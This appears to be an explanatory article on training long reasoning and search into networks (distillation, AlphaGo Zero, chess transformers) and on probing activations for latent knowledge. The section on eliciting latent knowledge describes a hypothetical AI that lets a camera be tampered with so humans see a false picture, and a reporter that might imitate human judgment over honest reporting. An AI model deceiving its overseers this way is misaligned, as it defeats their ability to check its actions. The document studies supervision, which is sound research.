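# Training long reasoning into model weights, and whether latent knowledge catches up

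## Long reasoning, fast answers and what a probe can read

Many artificial intelligence systems answer hard questions correctly only after long computation. A chess program searches through possible sequences of moves. A language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers train networks on the results of this computation so that the networks can later give some of the answers immediately. Other research reads information directly from a network's internal state rather than from the text it writes. Together, these two kinds of research raise the question of how much of what a system can work out slowly is also available quickly, either as an immediate answer or as information an observer can read inside the network.

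### One question, two ways of answering

A language model asked which weekday falls 100 days after a Tuesday can reply with a single word. It can also write out its reasoning before answering, noting that 14 weeks make 98 days, which leaves two days, and that two days after Tuesday is Thursday.

The immediate reply comes from one forward pass, a single run of the input through all the network's layers. Each pass yields one output token (a word or a piece of a word) or, in a game-playing network, one move. The number of layers is fixed, so a forward pass performs the same number of sequential operations whether the question concerns 100 days or 100 million. A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. Each token of that text joins the input to the next forward pass, so a calculation of 30 tokens gets 30 passes, and later passes can use the partial results written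 earlier (98 days, two left over).

How much written reasoning helps depends on the task. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small open models with and without it in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. Gemma 2 9B, the largest of them, judged 65.4 percent of logical deductions correctly when it answered at once and 89.6 percent when it reasoned in writing first. On questions about whether a social behaviour was acceptable, the same model scored 89.8 percent without written reasoning and 88.6 percent with it.

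### Distillation and amortization

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another model or of a slower procedure, the teacher. The name comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. A classifier gives a probability to every possible label, including the wrong ones, and the small probabilities carry information: a picture of a BMW has a slight chance of passing for a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of passing for a carrot. The student therefore trains on the teacher's whole distribution, softened by a temperature T:

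q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the network's raw score for label i, and q_i is the resulting probability. At T = 1, the probabilities are the network's ordinary output. A higher T flattens the distribution, so the small probabilities count for more. The student trains at the high temperature and runs at T = 1 afterwards.

Hinton and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten speech-recognition networks, which raised accuracy on short frames of audio from 58.9 to 61.1 percent but took ten times as much computation per prediction. A single student network of the original size, trained on the averaged predictions, reached 60.8 percent. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, they removed every 3 from the student's training set. After they corrected one bias term, the student still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned part of how the teacher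 generalizes, which it could not have learned from a list of stored answers.

Amortization is the wider idea of doing a computation once, in training, so that later answers of the same kind take less work. The term comes from work on probabilistic reasoning. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, described algorithms that compute in advance so they can answer a wide range of later queries quickly, and Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, argued that people do something similar. A memoryless algorithm repeats all its work when it gets the same query again, but human vision does not. Gershman and Goodman's example is a well-known puzzle picture of a dalmatian, which most people struggle to make out on first viewing and recognize instantly from then on.

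But questions rarely repeat exactly, and reuse is harder when they only resemble each other. Gershman and Goodman asked volunteers to guess which officers in a military hierarchy had defected, given what others in the hierarchy had done. One of the harder questions contained an easier one. When the easier question came first, a person's answer to it helped to predict their answer to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). The correlation disappeared when the order was reversed. In a second experiment, people were also faster when the easier question came first. These modest effects fit the idea that people store a partial result and build on it.

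Gershman and Goodman also point out that storing a more complex inference saves more time later but takes more memory, and that it makes more sense to use that memory for frequent questions than for rare ones. The weekday question has the same trade-off. A network that stored an answer for each starting day and each interval up to 1,000 days would need 7,000 entries and would fail at 1,001 days. A network that had learned to take remainders after division by seven would need far less memory and would keep working. We can distinguish the two only with questions that weren't in the training data, so a test of amortization that reuses training questions is of little use.

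### Attempts saved and steps saved

Training a model on the results of reasoning can reduce the computation it needs for later answers in two quite different ways, and reports of progress often don't make clear which one occurred.

Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens per attempt at a certain kind of problem and succeeds one time in ten. If a checker can recognize a correct answer, the model needs ten attempts on average, or 20,000 tokens. After training, it succeeds half the time and needs two attempts on average, or 4,000 tokens. The model uses four fifths fewer tokens because it needs fewer attempts, but it still writes out its reasoning in each one. If it has to answer in one word, it may do no better than before.

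Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time after 2,000 tokens of reasoning and 20 percent of the time with none. Training then raises its accuracy without reasoning to 65 percent. This is an example of steps saved, the form of amortization in which the model answers with fewer written steps or none. When the model answers immediately, it now gets (65 − 20) / (80 − 20), or three quarters, of the benefit of written reasoning.

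That fraction can be large, but it depends heavily on the questions. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) let the open model Qwen3.8-27B reason about multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, recorded the probabilities it gave to the options at the end of its reasoning, and trained the same model to produce those probabilities straight away. This is called self-distillation, because the teacher and student are copies of one model. On their benchmark of 10,938 questions, the original model scored 73.81 percent without reasoning and 79.49 percent with it. The trained student reached 79.24 percent in a single forward pass, about 96 percent of the gain. That figure probably overstates the effect of the training a little, since the original model sampled its written answers with some randomness while the student always returned its most probable option. On GPQA and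 MMLU-Pro, two benchmarks of difficult academic questions, the student recovered a quarter of the gain or less. Duan and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to weigh the evidence for and against each option in a single pass, but can't reproduce multi-step calculation that way, even after training on its outcome.

The usual way of distilling reasoning instead teaches a student model to write long reasoning traces of its own. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the standard pipeline, in which a teacher generates prompts, reasoning traces and answers, and a smaller student trains on all three. Such training can even make a model depend more on its written steps. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports that the average probability a medical model gave to its eventual answer before writing anything fell from 0.75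 to 0.64 after distillation on chains of thought. The distilled model also settled on its answer later in the text.

### What a probe reads

An immediate answer is one sign that a network has a piece of information. We can also look for the information in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as an input passes through. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) writes the activations of model f at layer l on input x as f_l(x), and defines the probe as a function g that maps f_l(x) to some property z. Training the probe does not change the model.

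A probe for yes-or-no questions can be very simple. Cox and colleagues took 500 training questions per task and recorded the model's activations at the last token before the chain of thought began. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and each new question is scored by how closely its activations align with it. They then used another 500 questions, not included in training, to test whether the scores separate the two answers.

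The usual measure of that separation is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Suppose three "yes" cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two "no" cases score 0.5 and 0.1. The "yes" case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order. The AUC uses no cut-off between "yes" and "no", so a value of 0.83 does not mean the probe is right 83 percent of the time. With more than two possible answers, researchers usually report accuracy and compare it with the accuracy of guessing.

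A flexible probe can score well by memorizing its training set, so a good score needs a control. Belinkov describes one by Hewitt and Liang, who retrain the probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that score from the real one. Linear probes, which only weight and add up activations, tend to do better on this test than complex ones. They are also preferable here because a large enough probe could take "Tuesday" and "100" from the activations and do the division itself, in which case its success would be little evidence of what the model had worked out.

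Belinkov stresses that a probe shows only a correlation, so even when it clearly succeeds, the model may not use the information it finds. When a probe fails, the information may be missing, or it may be in a form that a linear probe cannot reach, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes.

The choice of labels matters most here. Cox and colleagues labelled each question with the answer the model went on to give, right or wrong, so their probe predicts the model's output. On a task about spotting anachronisms, the probe's AUC for Qwen 2.5 7B rounds to 1.000, although the model answered only 87.0 percent of the questions correctly. A probe this accurate at predicting the model's output will give the wrong answer almost every time the model does. The probe in *LUMOS* (2026) instead takes the activations for a question with a proposed answer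 attached and learns to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. That is closer to reading the truth, although the network only has to check an answer, not find one.

When a model answers correctly, labels for the truth match labels for the model's answers, so a probe trained on them could be tracking either. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) separated the two by fine-tuning each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appeared, such as accepting a sum as true if its first digit was one too high. They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's, using only questions where Alice's and Bob's answers differ. An AUC of 1 means the probe follows the truth, and 0 means it follows Bob's mistaken answers. Probes on the middle layers mostly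 followed the truth.

### Why a supervisor would read activations

Latent knowledge is information held in a model's weights or activations, whether or not the model states it. Interest in reading it comes largely from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. The report describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system picks a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. In some sequences, the diamond is gone but the picture looks good because a thief has tampered with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some way to forecast the false picture correctly, so in this sense it "knows" about the tampering, while the people who judge the picture do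 not.

Christiano and colleagues propose a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation, so it can use what the predictor has already inferred about the situation. It is still unsolved how to ensure that the reporter reports this honestly, because one that imitates human judgment would do equally well in training.

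Weak-to-strong generalization attacks the same difficulty by experiment. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small model. They trained a large model on the small model's error-prone labels and asked how far the large model would rise above its teacher. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance)

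If a small model scores 60 percent, a large model trained on correct labels scores 80 and a large model trained on the small model's labels scores 70, the PGR is 0.5. Burns and colleagues found roughly this value on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. Adding a training term that rewarded confident predictions raised it to nearly 0.8. Results on other tasks were weaker. They hoped the weak supervisor would only have to elicit "what the strong model already knows", without teaching it anything. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, traces the main limits to the quality of the weak model and to the training objective.

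Both programmes assume that the model already has the knowledge. The reporter draws on computation that the predictor has done. Burns and colleagues describe the strong ceiling as everything the strong model knows, but it comes from a model that gives its label or chess move directly, so it excludes anything the model could have worked out by first writing thousands of tokens. If a model reaches an answer only through a long chain of thought, a supervisor has no answer to elicit before the chain begins.

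The words "Tuesday" and "100 days" already determine "Thursday", so any activations that preserve the question also preserve the answer in the information-theoretic sense. But a supervisor needs the answer in a form that a simple probe can read, and getting it into that form takes computation. Storing facts in the weights doesn't guarantee that this computation happens. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) finds that models often fail to draw deductions from facts they learned in training, and that letting them think first fixes many of the failures.

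In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) applied a probe to a model working on a synthetic puzzle, before it had written anything. The probe identified the final answer 17.8 percent of the time, compared with 18.0 percent for guessing. After reasoning in writing, the model was right in 98.7 percent of cases. Han and colleagues note that the probe's failure does not prove the information was absent. By contrast, *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that answers to easier exam questions are readable well before the reasoning starts, while answers to hard science questions become readable only gradually.

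### Three frontiers and a lag

Three limits on the same system, at the same time, make the comparison exact.

- The reasoning frontier is the hardest questions the system answers correctly with its full reasoning budget.
- The direct-answer frontier is the hardest questions it answers correctly with no written reasoning or search.
- The probe-readable frontier is the hardest questions whose correct answer a probe can read from activations before reasoning begins.

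The lag is the distance from the reasoning frontier to either of the other two, so a reported lag should specify which. "Hardest" requires a scale of difficulty, such as the number of consecutive steps in a solution or the time a skilled person needs, and "correctly" requires a pass mark, such as half of the attempts. Many studies have no such scale and instead report the difference in accuracy on a fixed set of questions. This works as a substitute until the reasoning scores approach 100 percent. After that, the difference can only shrink, even if the reasoning frontier is still advancing on harder questions outside the set.

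The two fast frontiers should be close to each other on multiple-choice questions. A language model's output layer is a linear readout of the last layer's activations, so a well-trained linear probe should rarely do much worse than the direct answer. The probe can do better when the model's activations encode the right answer but its output is different, as Mallen and colleagues arranged for Bob. The probe-readable frontier also depends on which probes are allowed, because a powerful probe can start to do the reasoning itself.

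Saying that the fast frontiers catch up can then mean at least two things. If R(t) is the reasoning frontier at time t and F(t) is either fast frontier, catching up with today's reasoning means F(t) ≥ R(t), a lag of zero. Catching up with earlier reasoning means F(t) ≥ R(t − d) for some delay d, such as a year. Invented figures, measured in solution steps, show how much the two claims differ.

| | Reasoning frontier | Direct-answer frontier | Lag |
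|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 20 steps | 5 steps | 15 steps |
| This year | 60 steps | 25 steps | 35 steps |

This year's model directly answers every question that last year's model had to reason about, and more, so direct answering has caught up with a delay of under a year. Over the same period, the lag has more than doubled, while the direct-answer frontier has risen from a quarter of the reasoning frontier to over two fifths of it. Someone could quote any of these three numbers as the trend. The delay is the most robust because it depends only on which questions are harder than which, so it stays the same whatever units are used for difficulty.

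For someone supervising a running system, though, even a short delay may be too long. A probe that reads everything last year's model could work out still misses the conclusions that only this year's model reaches, after long reasoning. Those conclusions are likely to be the hardest for people to check by other means.

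## AlphaGo Zero and chess networks: search trained into a network

Board games offer the most direct measurements of the lag, because the same network can choose moves with or without a search, and match results place both versions on a single scale of strength. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It began with random play and learned only from games against itself (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). After 40 days of training it was stronger than every earlier version of AlphaGo, including the one that had beaten the world's top-ranked player.

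### Expert iteration step by step

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named the method expert iteration. They developed it independently of DeepMind and tested it on the board game Hex. The method pairs a fast neural network, the apprentice, with a slow search, the expert, and repeats four steps:

1. Self-play produces a set of game positions.
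2. The expert searches from each position and returns improved probabilities for the possible moves.
3. The apprentice trains to give those probabilities in a single forward pass.
4. The new apprentice goes into the search, which makes the expert stronger for the next round.

AlphaGo Zero's apprentice is a network f with weights θ. It takes a board position s and gives two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

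Here p contains a probability for each legal move, and v is an estimate of the game's result. The expert is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations through many short simulations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out how a simulation works. It starts at the current position, and at each position already in the tree it follows the move a with the highest value of

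Q(s,a) + c_puct · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average estimate from earlier simulations that tried the move, P(s,a) is the network's probability for it, N(s,a) is the number of earlier visits, and c_puct is a constant. The second part of the formula shrinks as a move collects visits, so the search gradually shifts from moves with a high network probability to moves with a high average estimate.

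Suppose c_puct is 1 and 100 simulations have passed through a position. Move A has 79 visits, a network probability of 0.6 and an average of 0.50, which gives 0.50 + 0.6 × 10 / 80 = 0.575. Move B has 19 visits, a probability of 0.3 and an average of 0.45, which gives 0.45 + 0.3 × 10 / 20 = 0.60. The next simulation therefore tries B, although A has the better average.

When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network computes p and v for it in one forward pass, and v is added to the averages of all the moves that led there. Each move's search probability is its share of the visits at the starting position, and π is the list of these probabilities. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move and played 25,000 games per iteration, as DeepMind reports in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017).

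Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the training loss for AlphaZero, a more general successor that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaGo Zero's loss has the same form:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

- The squared error (z − v)² compares the game's result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with the network's estimate v. A position with v = 0.2 from a game that ended in a win contributes 0.64.
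- The cross-entropy −πᵀ log p adds up −π_a log p_a over all moves a, and it is smallest when p equals π. If the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the search returns 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, this term is 1.18. Training can bring it down to 0.80.
- The regularization term c‖θ‖² is a small constant times the sum of the squared weights. It keeps the weights small, which reduces overfitting.

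The cross-entropy term distills the search into the network by training a single forward pass to reproduce what took up to 1,600 passes to compute. The squared-error term adds information from outside any one search, because z depends on how the rest of the game went.

### Hex: a gap that closes and reopens

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. Anthony and colleagues used a 9×9 board. Before running the full loop, they tested how well a network could imitate an MCTS that had no network to guide it. This search ran 10,000 simulations per move and judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game.

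In a comparison on 100,000 positions, one network learned only which move the search chose, while another learned each move's share of the search's visits. Both mispredicted the search's choice about 47 percent of the time, but the network trained on visit shares was 50 points stronger on the Elo scale of playing strength. A 200-point lead means an expected score of about 75 percent, as *truth from zero* (2017) explains. When two moves are about equally good, the search divides its visits between them, so a network trained on the shares uses less of its capacity on choices that hardly matter.

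After training on 300,000 more positions from its own play, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to imitate. One forward pass now played as well as the search's 10,000 simulations, so the network no longer lagged behind it.

The network had caught up with the weak search it was trained on. Anthony and colleagues then put the network into that search, and the new version beat the old one in 97 percent of games. Doubling the old search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56 percent against the original.

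The same pattern continued over longer training. Later apprentices comfortably beat the experts from earlier rounds, so direct play kept catching up with past search. Anthony and colleagues also note that the expert's strength sets an upper bound on the next apprentice's. It follows that a lag of zero would leave the apprentice nothing to learn from its expert's moves, so expert iteration works only as long as search is still ahead. (Whether such a gap must eventually close is the subject of a more general model, iterated distillation and amplification.)

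The final program, which used search, won 75.3 percent of games against MoHex 1.0 when both ran 10,000 iterations per move, and 59.3 percent when MoHex ran ten times as many. MoHex 1.0 was a version of the program that had dominated Hex tournaments since 2009. The training curves had not yet levelled off, so we can't infer from these experiments how large the lag would be after much longer training. AlphaGo Zero, which used about 100,000 times as much computation in training, is a better test.

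### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

If one player's Elo rating is D points below another's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, DeepMind gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185 with search. The raw network, which plays its most probable move after one forward pass, has a rating of 3,055. The difference of 2,130 points implies that the raw network would score about one point in 211,000 games against the version with search. Nobody can measure a difference this large from games between the two alone, because the weaker player would hardly ever win, so the exact number means little. But after 40 days of training on the search's own move probabilities, the raw network was still far weaker than AlphaGo Zero with search.

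In 2017, a single forward pass of AlphaGo Zero's raw network was almost as strong as AlphaGo's search from two years earlier, but far weaker than its search from 18 months earlier. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the professional player Fan Hui in 2015 with a search running on 176 graphics processors, has a rating of 3,144, and the raw network would score about 37 percent against it. The raw network would score about 2 percent against AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and has a rating of 3,739.

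Later measurements suggest that more training would not have closed the gap. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) rates the open-source program KataGo at different search budgets. Its latest network had a rating of about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional. With 512 simulations per move it reached about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human player and an average gain of 196 points for each doubling of the search. Weaker KataGo networks had lower ratings but gained from search in much the same way.

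*ELF OpenGo* (2019), a reimplementation of AlphaZero, also reports a gain of about 200 points per doubling for its final model. At that rate, 1,600 simulations would add roughly 2,130 points. The match with AlphaGo Zero's gap is partly luck, because AlphaGo Zero's rated games may have used a different search budget, but it suggests the three programs behave alike. In Go, then, training seems to raise both frontiers by a similar number of rating points, since a better network also improves the search.

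Chess shows a similar pattern, with smaller differences. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) trained a network with limited computing power and measured it at 1,658 points without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's design, each with and without search.

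| Program | Search per move | Network alone | With search | Expected score of network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | not specified | 3,055 | 5,185 | 1 in 211,000 |
| KataGo (Go) | 512 simulations | 2,738 | 4,500 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 2026 self-play chess network | 100,000 searches | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1 in 9,600 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 400 simulations | 1,777 | 2,470 | 1.8 percent |
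| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2,292 | 2,858 | 3.7 percent |

Only AlphaZero and Leela share a rating scale, because they played in the same tournament. Leela has the stronger network and the smaller gap, 566 points compared with AlphaZero's 693. Strong chess players draw so often that, as Silver and colleagues point out, differences at the top of the scale are compressed. Leela's smaller gap therefore does not show that the lag is closing. A search that rarely loses has little room to improve its results, and the gap can narrow without the network learning to calculate any further ahead.

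### Chess without search

AlphaZero and Leela train their networks mainly to guide a search. Ruoss and colleagues instead tested how well a network could play without search. They trained it on evaluations from Stockfish 16 rather than in a self-play loop. Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, combines a very fast search with a small evaluation network.

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" took 10 million human games from the online chess site Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a move, which would have taken a single process 8,864 days. The paper then trained transformers, the type of network that underlies most language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters and 16 layers.

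To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and picks the move with the best predicted result. It never examines the opponent's replies, but it still uses more than one forward pass, and the extra passes could matter. In tests with a smaller network, this method solved 83.3 percent of chess puzzles, while a network that output a move directly in one pass solved 65.7 percent. Much of that gap comes from training data, though, because there are about 29 times as many position-and-move pairs as positions to train on.

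The largest network solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved only if every move was correct. AlphaZero with search solved 95.6 percent, and Stockfish 99.8 percent. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorization can't explain the network's score. In the tournament, the network had a rating of 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish used to train it. With that gap, it would be expected to score about 8.5 percent of the points against Stockfish. The rating rose with network size, from 2,025 at 9 million parameters to 2,259 at 136 million, but the next doubling added only 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether further scaling would close the gap.

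The same network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. The post *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* disputed the grandmaster description, which Ruoss and colleagues limit to games against humans. They suggest three reasons for the difference of almost 600 points between the network's ratings against humans and programs. Human and computer players on Lichess rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable. Humans often resign in lost positions, while programs play on. Programs may also be better at exploiting the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

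Several kinds of position cause trouble:

- **Repetition.** A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network sees only the current board. It can't plan to avoid such a draw.
- **Won positions.** Stockfish's estimate is 100 percent for every forced checkmate, however long, so the network has no reason to choose the quickest. In one game it had a checkmate in three moves available and started one in five. It can switch between winning plans until it makes a mistake.
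- **Tactics.** The network sometimes overlooks a short sequence of forcing moves that a search would find.

The input causes the repetition problem, and the labels cause most of the problem with won positions. Tactical mistakes are the clearest evidence of a lag, because further calculation would have helped in those positions. The Lichess program also had help from Stockfish. When each of its five best moves had a predicted chance of winning above 99 percent, it played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest.

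Networks from the Leela project soon did better. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that a transformer called BT4 was nearly 300 points stronger without search than the project's best convolutional network, the older design that AlphaZero used. A convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring squares, so it takes at least seven layers for information to cross the board from one corner to the opposite one. According to Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), BT4 solved more puzzles in a single forward pass than DeepMind's network did by evaluating every legal move. Of two older Leela networks with identical designs, the one with more reinforcement learning did considerably better on the hardest puzzles.

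*Chessformer* (2026) describes a later network of this type with 191 million parameters. Leela programs that combined these networks with search finished ahead of Stockfish in several elite tournaments, so the improvements to the network also made the full program stronger. In some positions, this kind of learned judgment is more useful than a very deep search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes a game in which Leela, using a similar network, was losing but built a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the opponent can't break through. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated its own position as winning, and it did so for over 100 more moves before the game ended in a draw.

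Estimates of how strong the best searchless networks are differ. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) puts such networks, including BT4, at up to human master strength, while Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe BT4 as grandmaster-level. Lin and colleagues report that BT4 won all five of its games against a human player rated above 2,100, but that opponent is too weak to establish whether BT4 plays at grandmaster level.

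*Beyond Search-Imitation* also questions whether imitating a search is the best way to train a network that will play without one. The training games come from a player that uses search, but the network on its own makes different mistakes and reaches positions that are rare in those games. The paper proposes letting the searchless network play its own games and rewarding it for results, instead of training it to match a search's visit counts. If this works, some of the lag in the table comes from how researchers trained the networks, and better training could remove it without changing the number of layers.

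### Chess concepts and future moves in the activations

The ratings measure how well a network plays in one pass, but not how it chooses a move. McGrath and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes to predict the values of human chess concepts, such as king safety, from AlphaZero's activations at successive stages of training. By the end, the probes could predict many of the concepts accurately, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and its loss did not reward human-like play. Many concepts became predictable from the activations in the same period that AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed quickly.

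Most of these concepts describe the current board, so a network could represent them without calculating ahead. Finding them with simple probes is evidence that AlphaZero's activations contain some of the summaries that people use. Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They extracted candidates from AlphaZero's activations without human labels, chose positions that illustrated each one, and gave these to four top grandmasters to study. They conclude that experts can understand and apply such concepts. This is encouraging for supervision because the researchers did not need to know in advance what they were looking for.

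Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network playing without search, which gives it a rating above 2,600 on Lichess. They chose tactical puzzles with a single best line of play in which the first move is hard to find without considering what follows. They asked whether the third move of the line (Leela's next move after the opponent's reply) is already present in the activations when the network chooses the first.

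"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" reports that a simple probe on the activations of Leela Chess Zero's network identified the third move of the best line with 92 percent accuracy. A probe shows only a correlation, so the paper also tested whether the network uses this information. It used activation patching, which replaces the activations at one square with those from a different version of the position, and measured how much less likely the correct first move became. Patching the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. The paper also identified attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between squares, that carry information from the third move's square back to the first move's.

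The 92 percent figure applies only to puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected because look-ahead was likely to matter, so it does not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. Cruz (2025) extended the work to longer lines in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several alternative lines. How far it looks ahead varies greatly from one position to another.

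### Stored answers or a short search

A network could produce good moves in one pass because it has stored answers, or because it has learned to calculate. It has not stored whole positions, since almost every chess game soon reaches a position nobody has played before, but it could have stored patterns. A chess player who recognizes a familiar checkmating pattern remembers all its moves together, without working them out. If Leela's network did the same, the third move would be readable from its activations even though the network had never calculated it.

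The patching results are evidence that the network does not rely only on stored patterns. In a search, the consequences of a move affect whether the program chooses it, and Jenner and colleagues found information flowing from consequences to choice inside the network. Cruz's evidence that the network considers alternative lines also suggests search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that, on boards unlike those in training, searchless networks can recombine what they have learned, which a collection of fixed patterns would not explain well.

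Still, this kind of search is very limited. MCTS can run another thousand simulations when a position is difficult, but a network with 15 layers applies the same 15 layers to every position. Adding layers helps only up to a point, at least with current training. When Ruoss and colleagues varied depth while keeping the number of parameters constant, puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7 percent with two layers to 81.3 percent with 16, then fell slightly to 79.5 percent with 32.

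Even when the look-ahead succeeds, it does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solution appears in the middle layers of Leela's network but not in its final output. It concludes that the look-ahead works normally in these cases, but that learned preferences about which moves are usually good override it. The network's choice therefore seems to combine a short calculation with stored judgment.

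In these puzzles, a probe on the middle layers could read a correct move that the network does not play, so the probe-readable frontier is slightly ahead of the direct-answer frontier. But to match the full program, a probe would also have to find moves that Leela finds only after hundreds of simulations, and none of these experiments tested probes on such moves.

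## Iterated distillation and amplification: does the gap close when the loop repeats?

Expert iteration needs a slow procedure that makes better choices than the network being trained. In board games, that procedure is tree search. Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, proposed a similar loop for open-ended questions, with a person and many copies of a fast AI model in place of the search. This became known as iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, the person uses the copies as assistants to answer harder questions than one copy could. In the distillation step, a new fast model learns to give those answers directly. Copies of the new model then serve as the assistants in the next round.

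### One round of the loop

Christiano gives the example of asking whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. The fast model, A, outputs "I don't know." A person then asks A three easier questions: how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and how much sugar does. A gives 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so the person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. Together, the person and A form the amplified system, A⁺. Christiano imagines that A runs in one second and that A⁺ may take a day. Distillation trains the next A to answer the original question in one call.

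With H for the person, each round is

A_(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A_n))

The work packed into one model call could grow exponentially as the loop repeats. Suppose A_0 contributes nothing, and in every round one person produces each amplified answer by consulting two copies of the current model. If distillation is perfect, a call to A_1 does the work of one person, A_2 the work of three, A_3 the work of seven, and A_n the work of 2^n − 1. After ten rounds, a single call does the work of 1,023 people.

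Christiano notes that, under some simple assumptions, repeated amplification with no losses converges to a fixed point, a policy that further amplification leaves unchanged. Reasoning would then add nothing to the direct answer, so the lag would be zero. He adds that this ideal policy is uncomputable, so a real model could at best approximate it.

### What Christiano took from AlphaGo Zero

Christiano compared iterated distillation and amplification to AlphaGo Zero in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). The network, which outputs move probabilities p and a value estimate v, corresponds to A, and Monte Carlo tree search is the amplification. As p improves, the search improves too, so the target p is trained to match keeps changing.

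The parallel interested Christiano because of its implications for safety. Reinforcement learning optimizes a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that captures what people care about. AlphaGo Zero learns its move probabilities by imitating a procedure that improves on them. If researchers had a procedure that made a system more capable while keeping it aligned, meaning that it still tries to do what its operators want, they could apply it repeatedly. Christiano thought that tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would not keep a system aligned, but that giving an already aligned system more time to think might.

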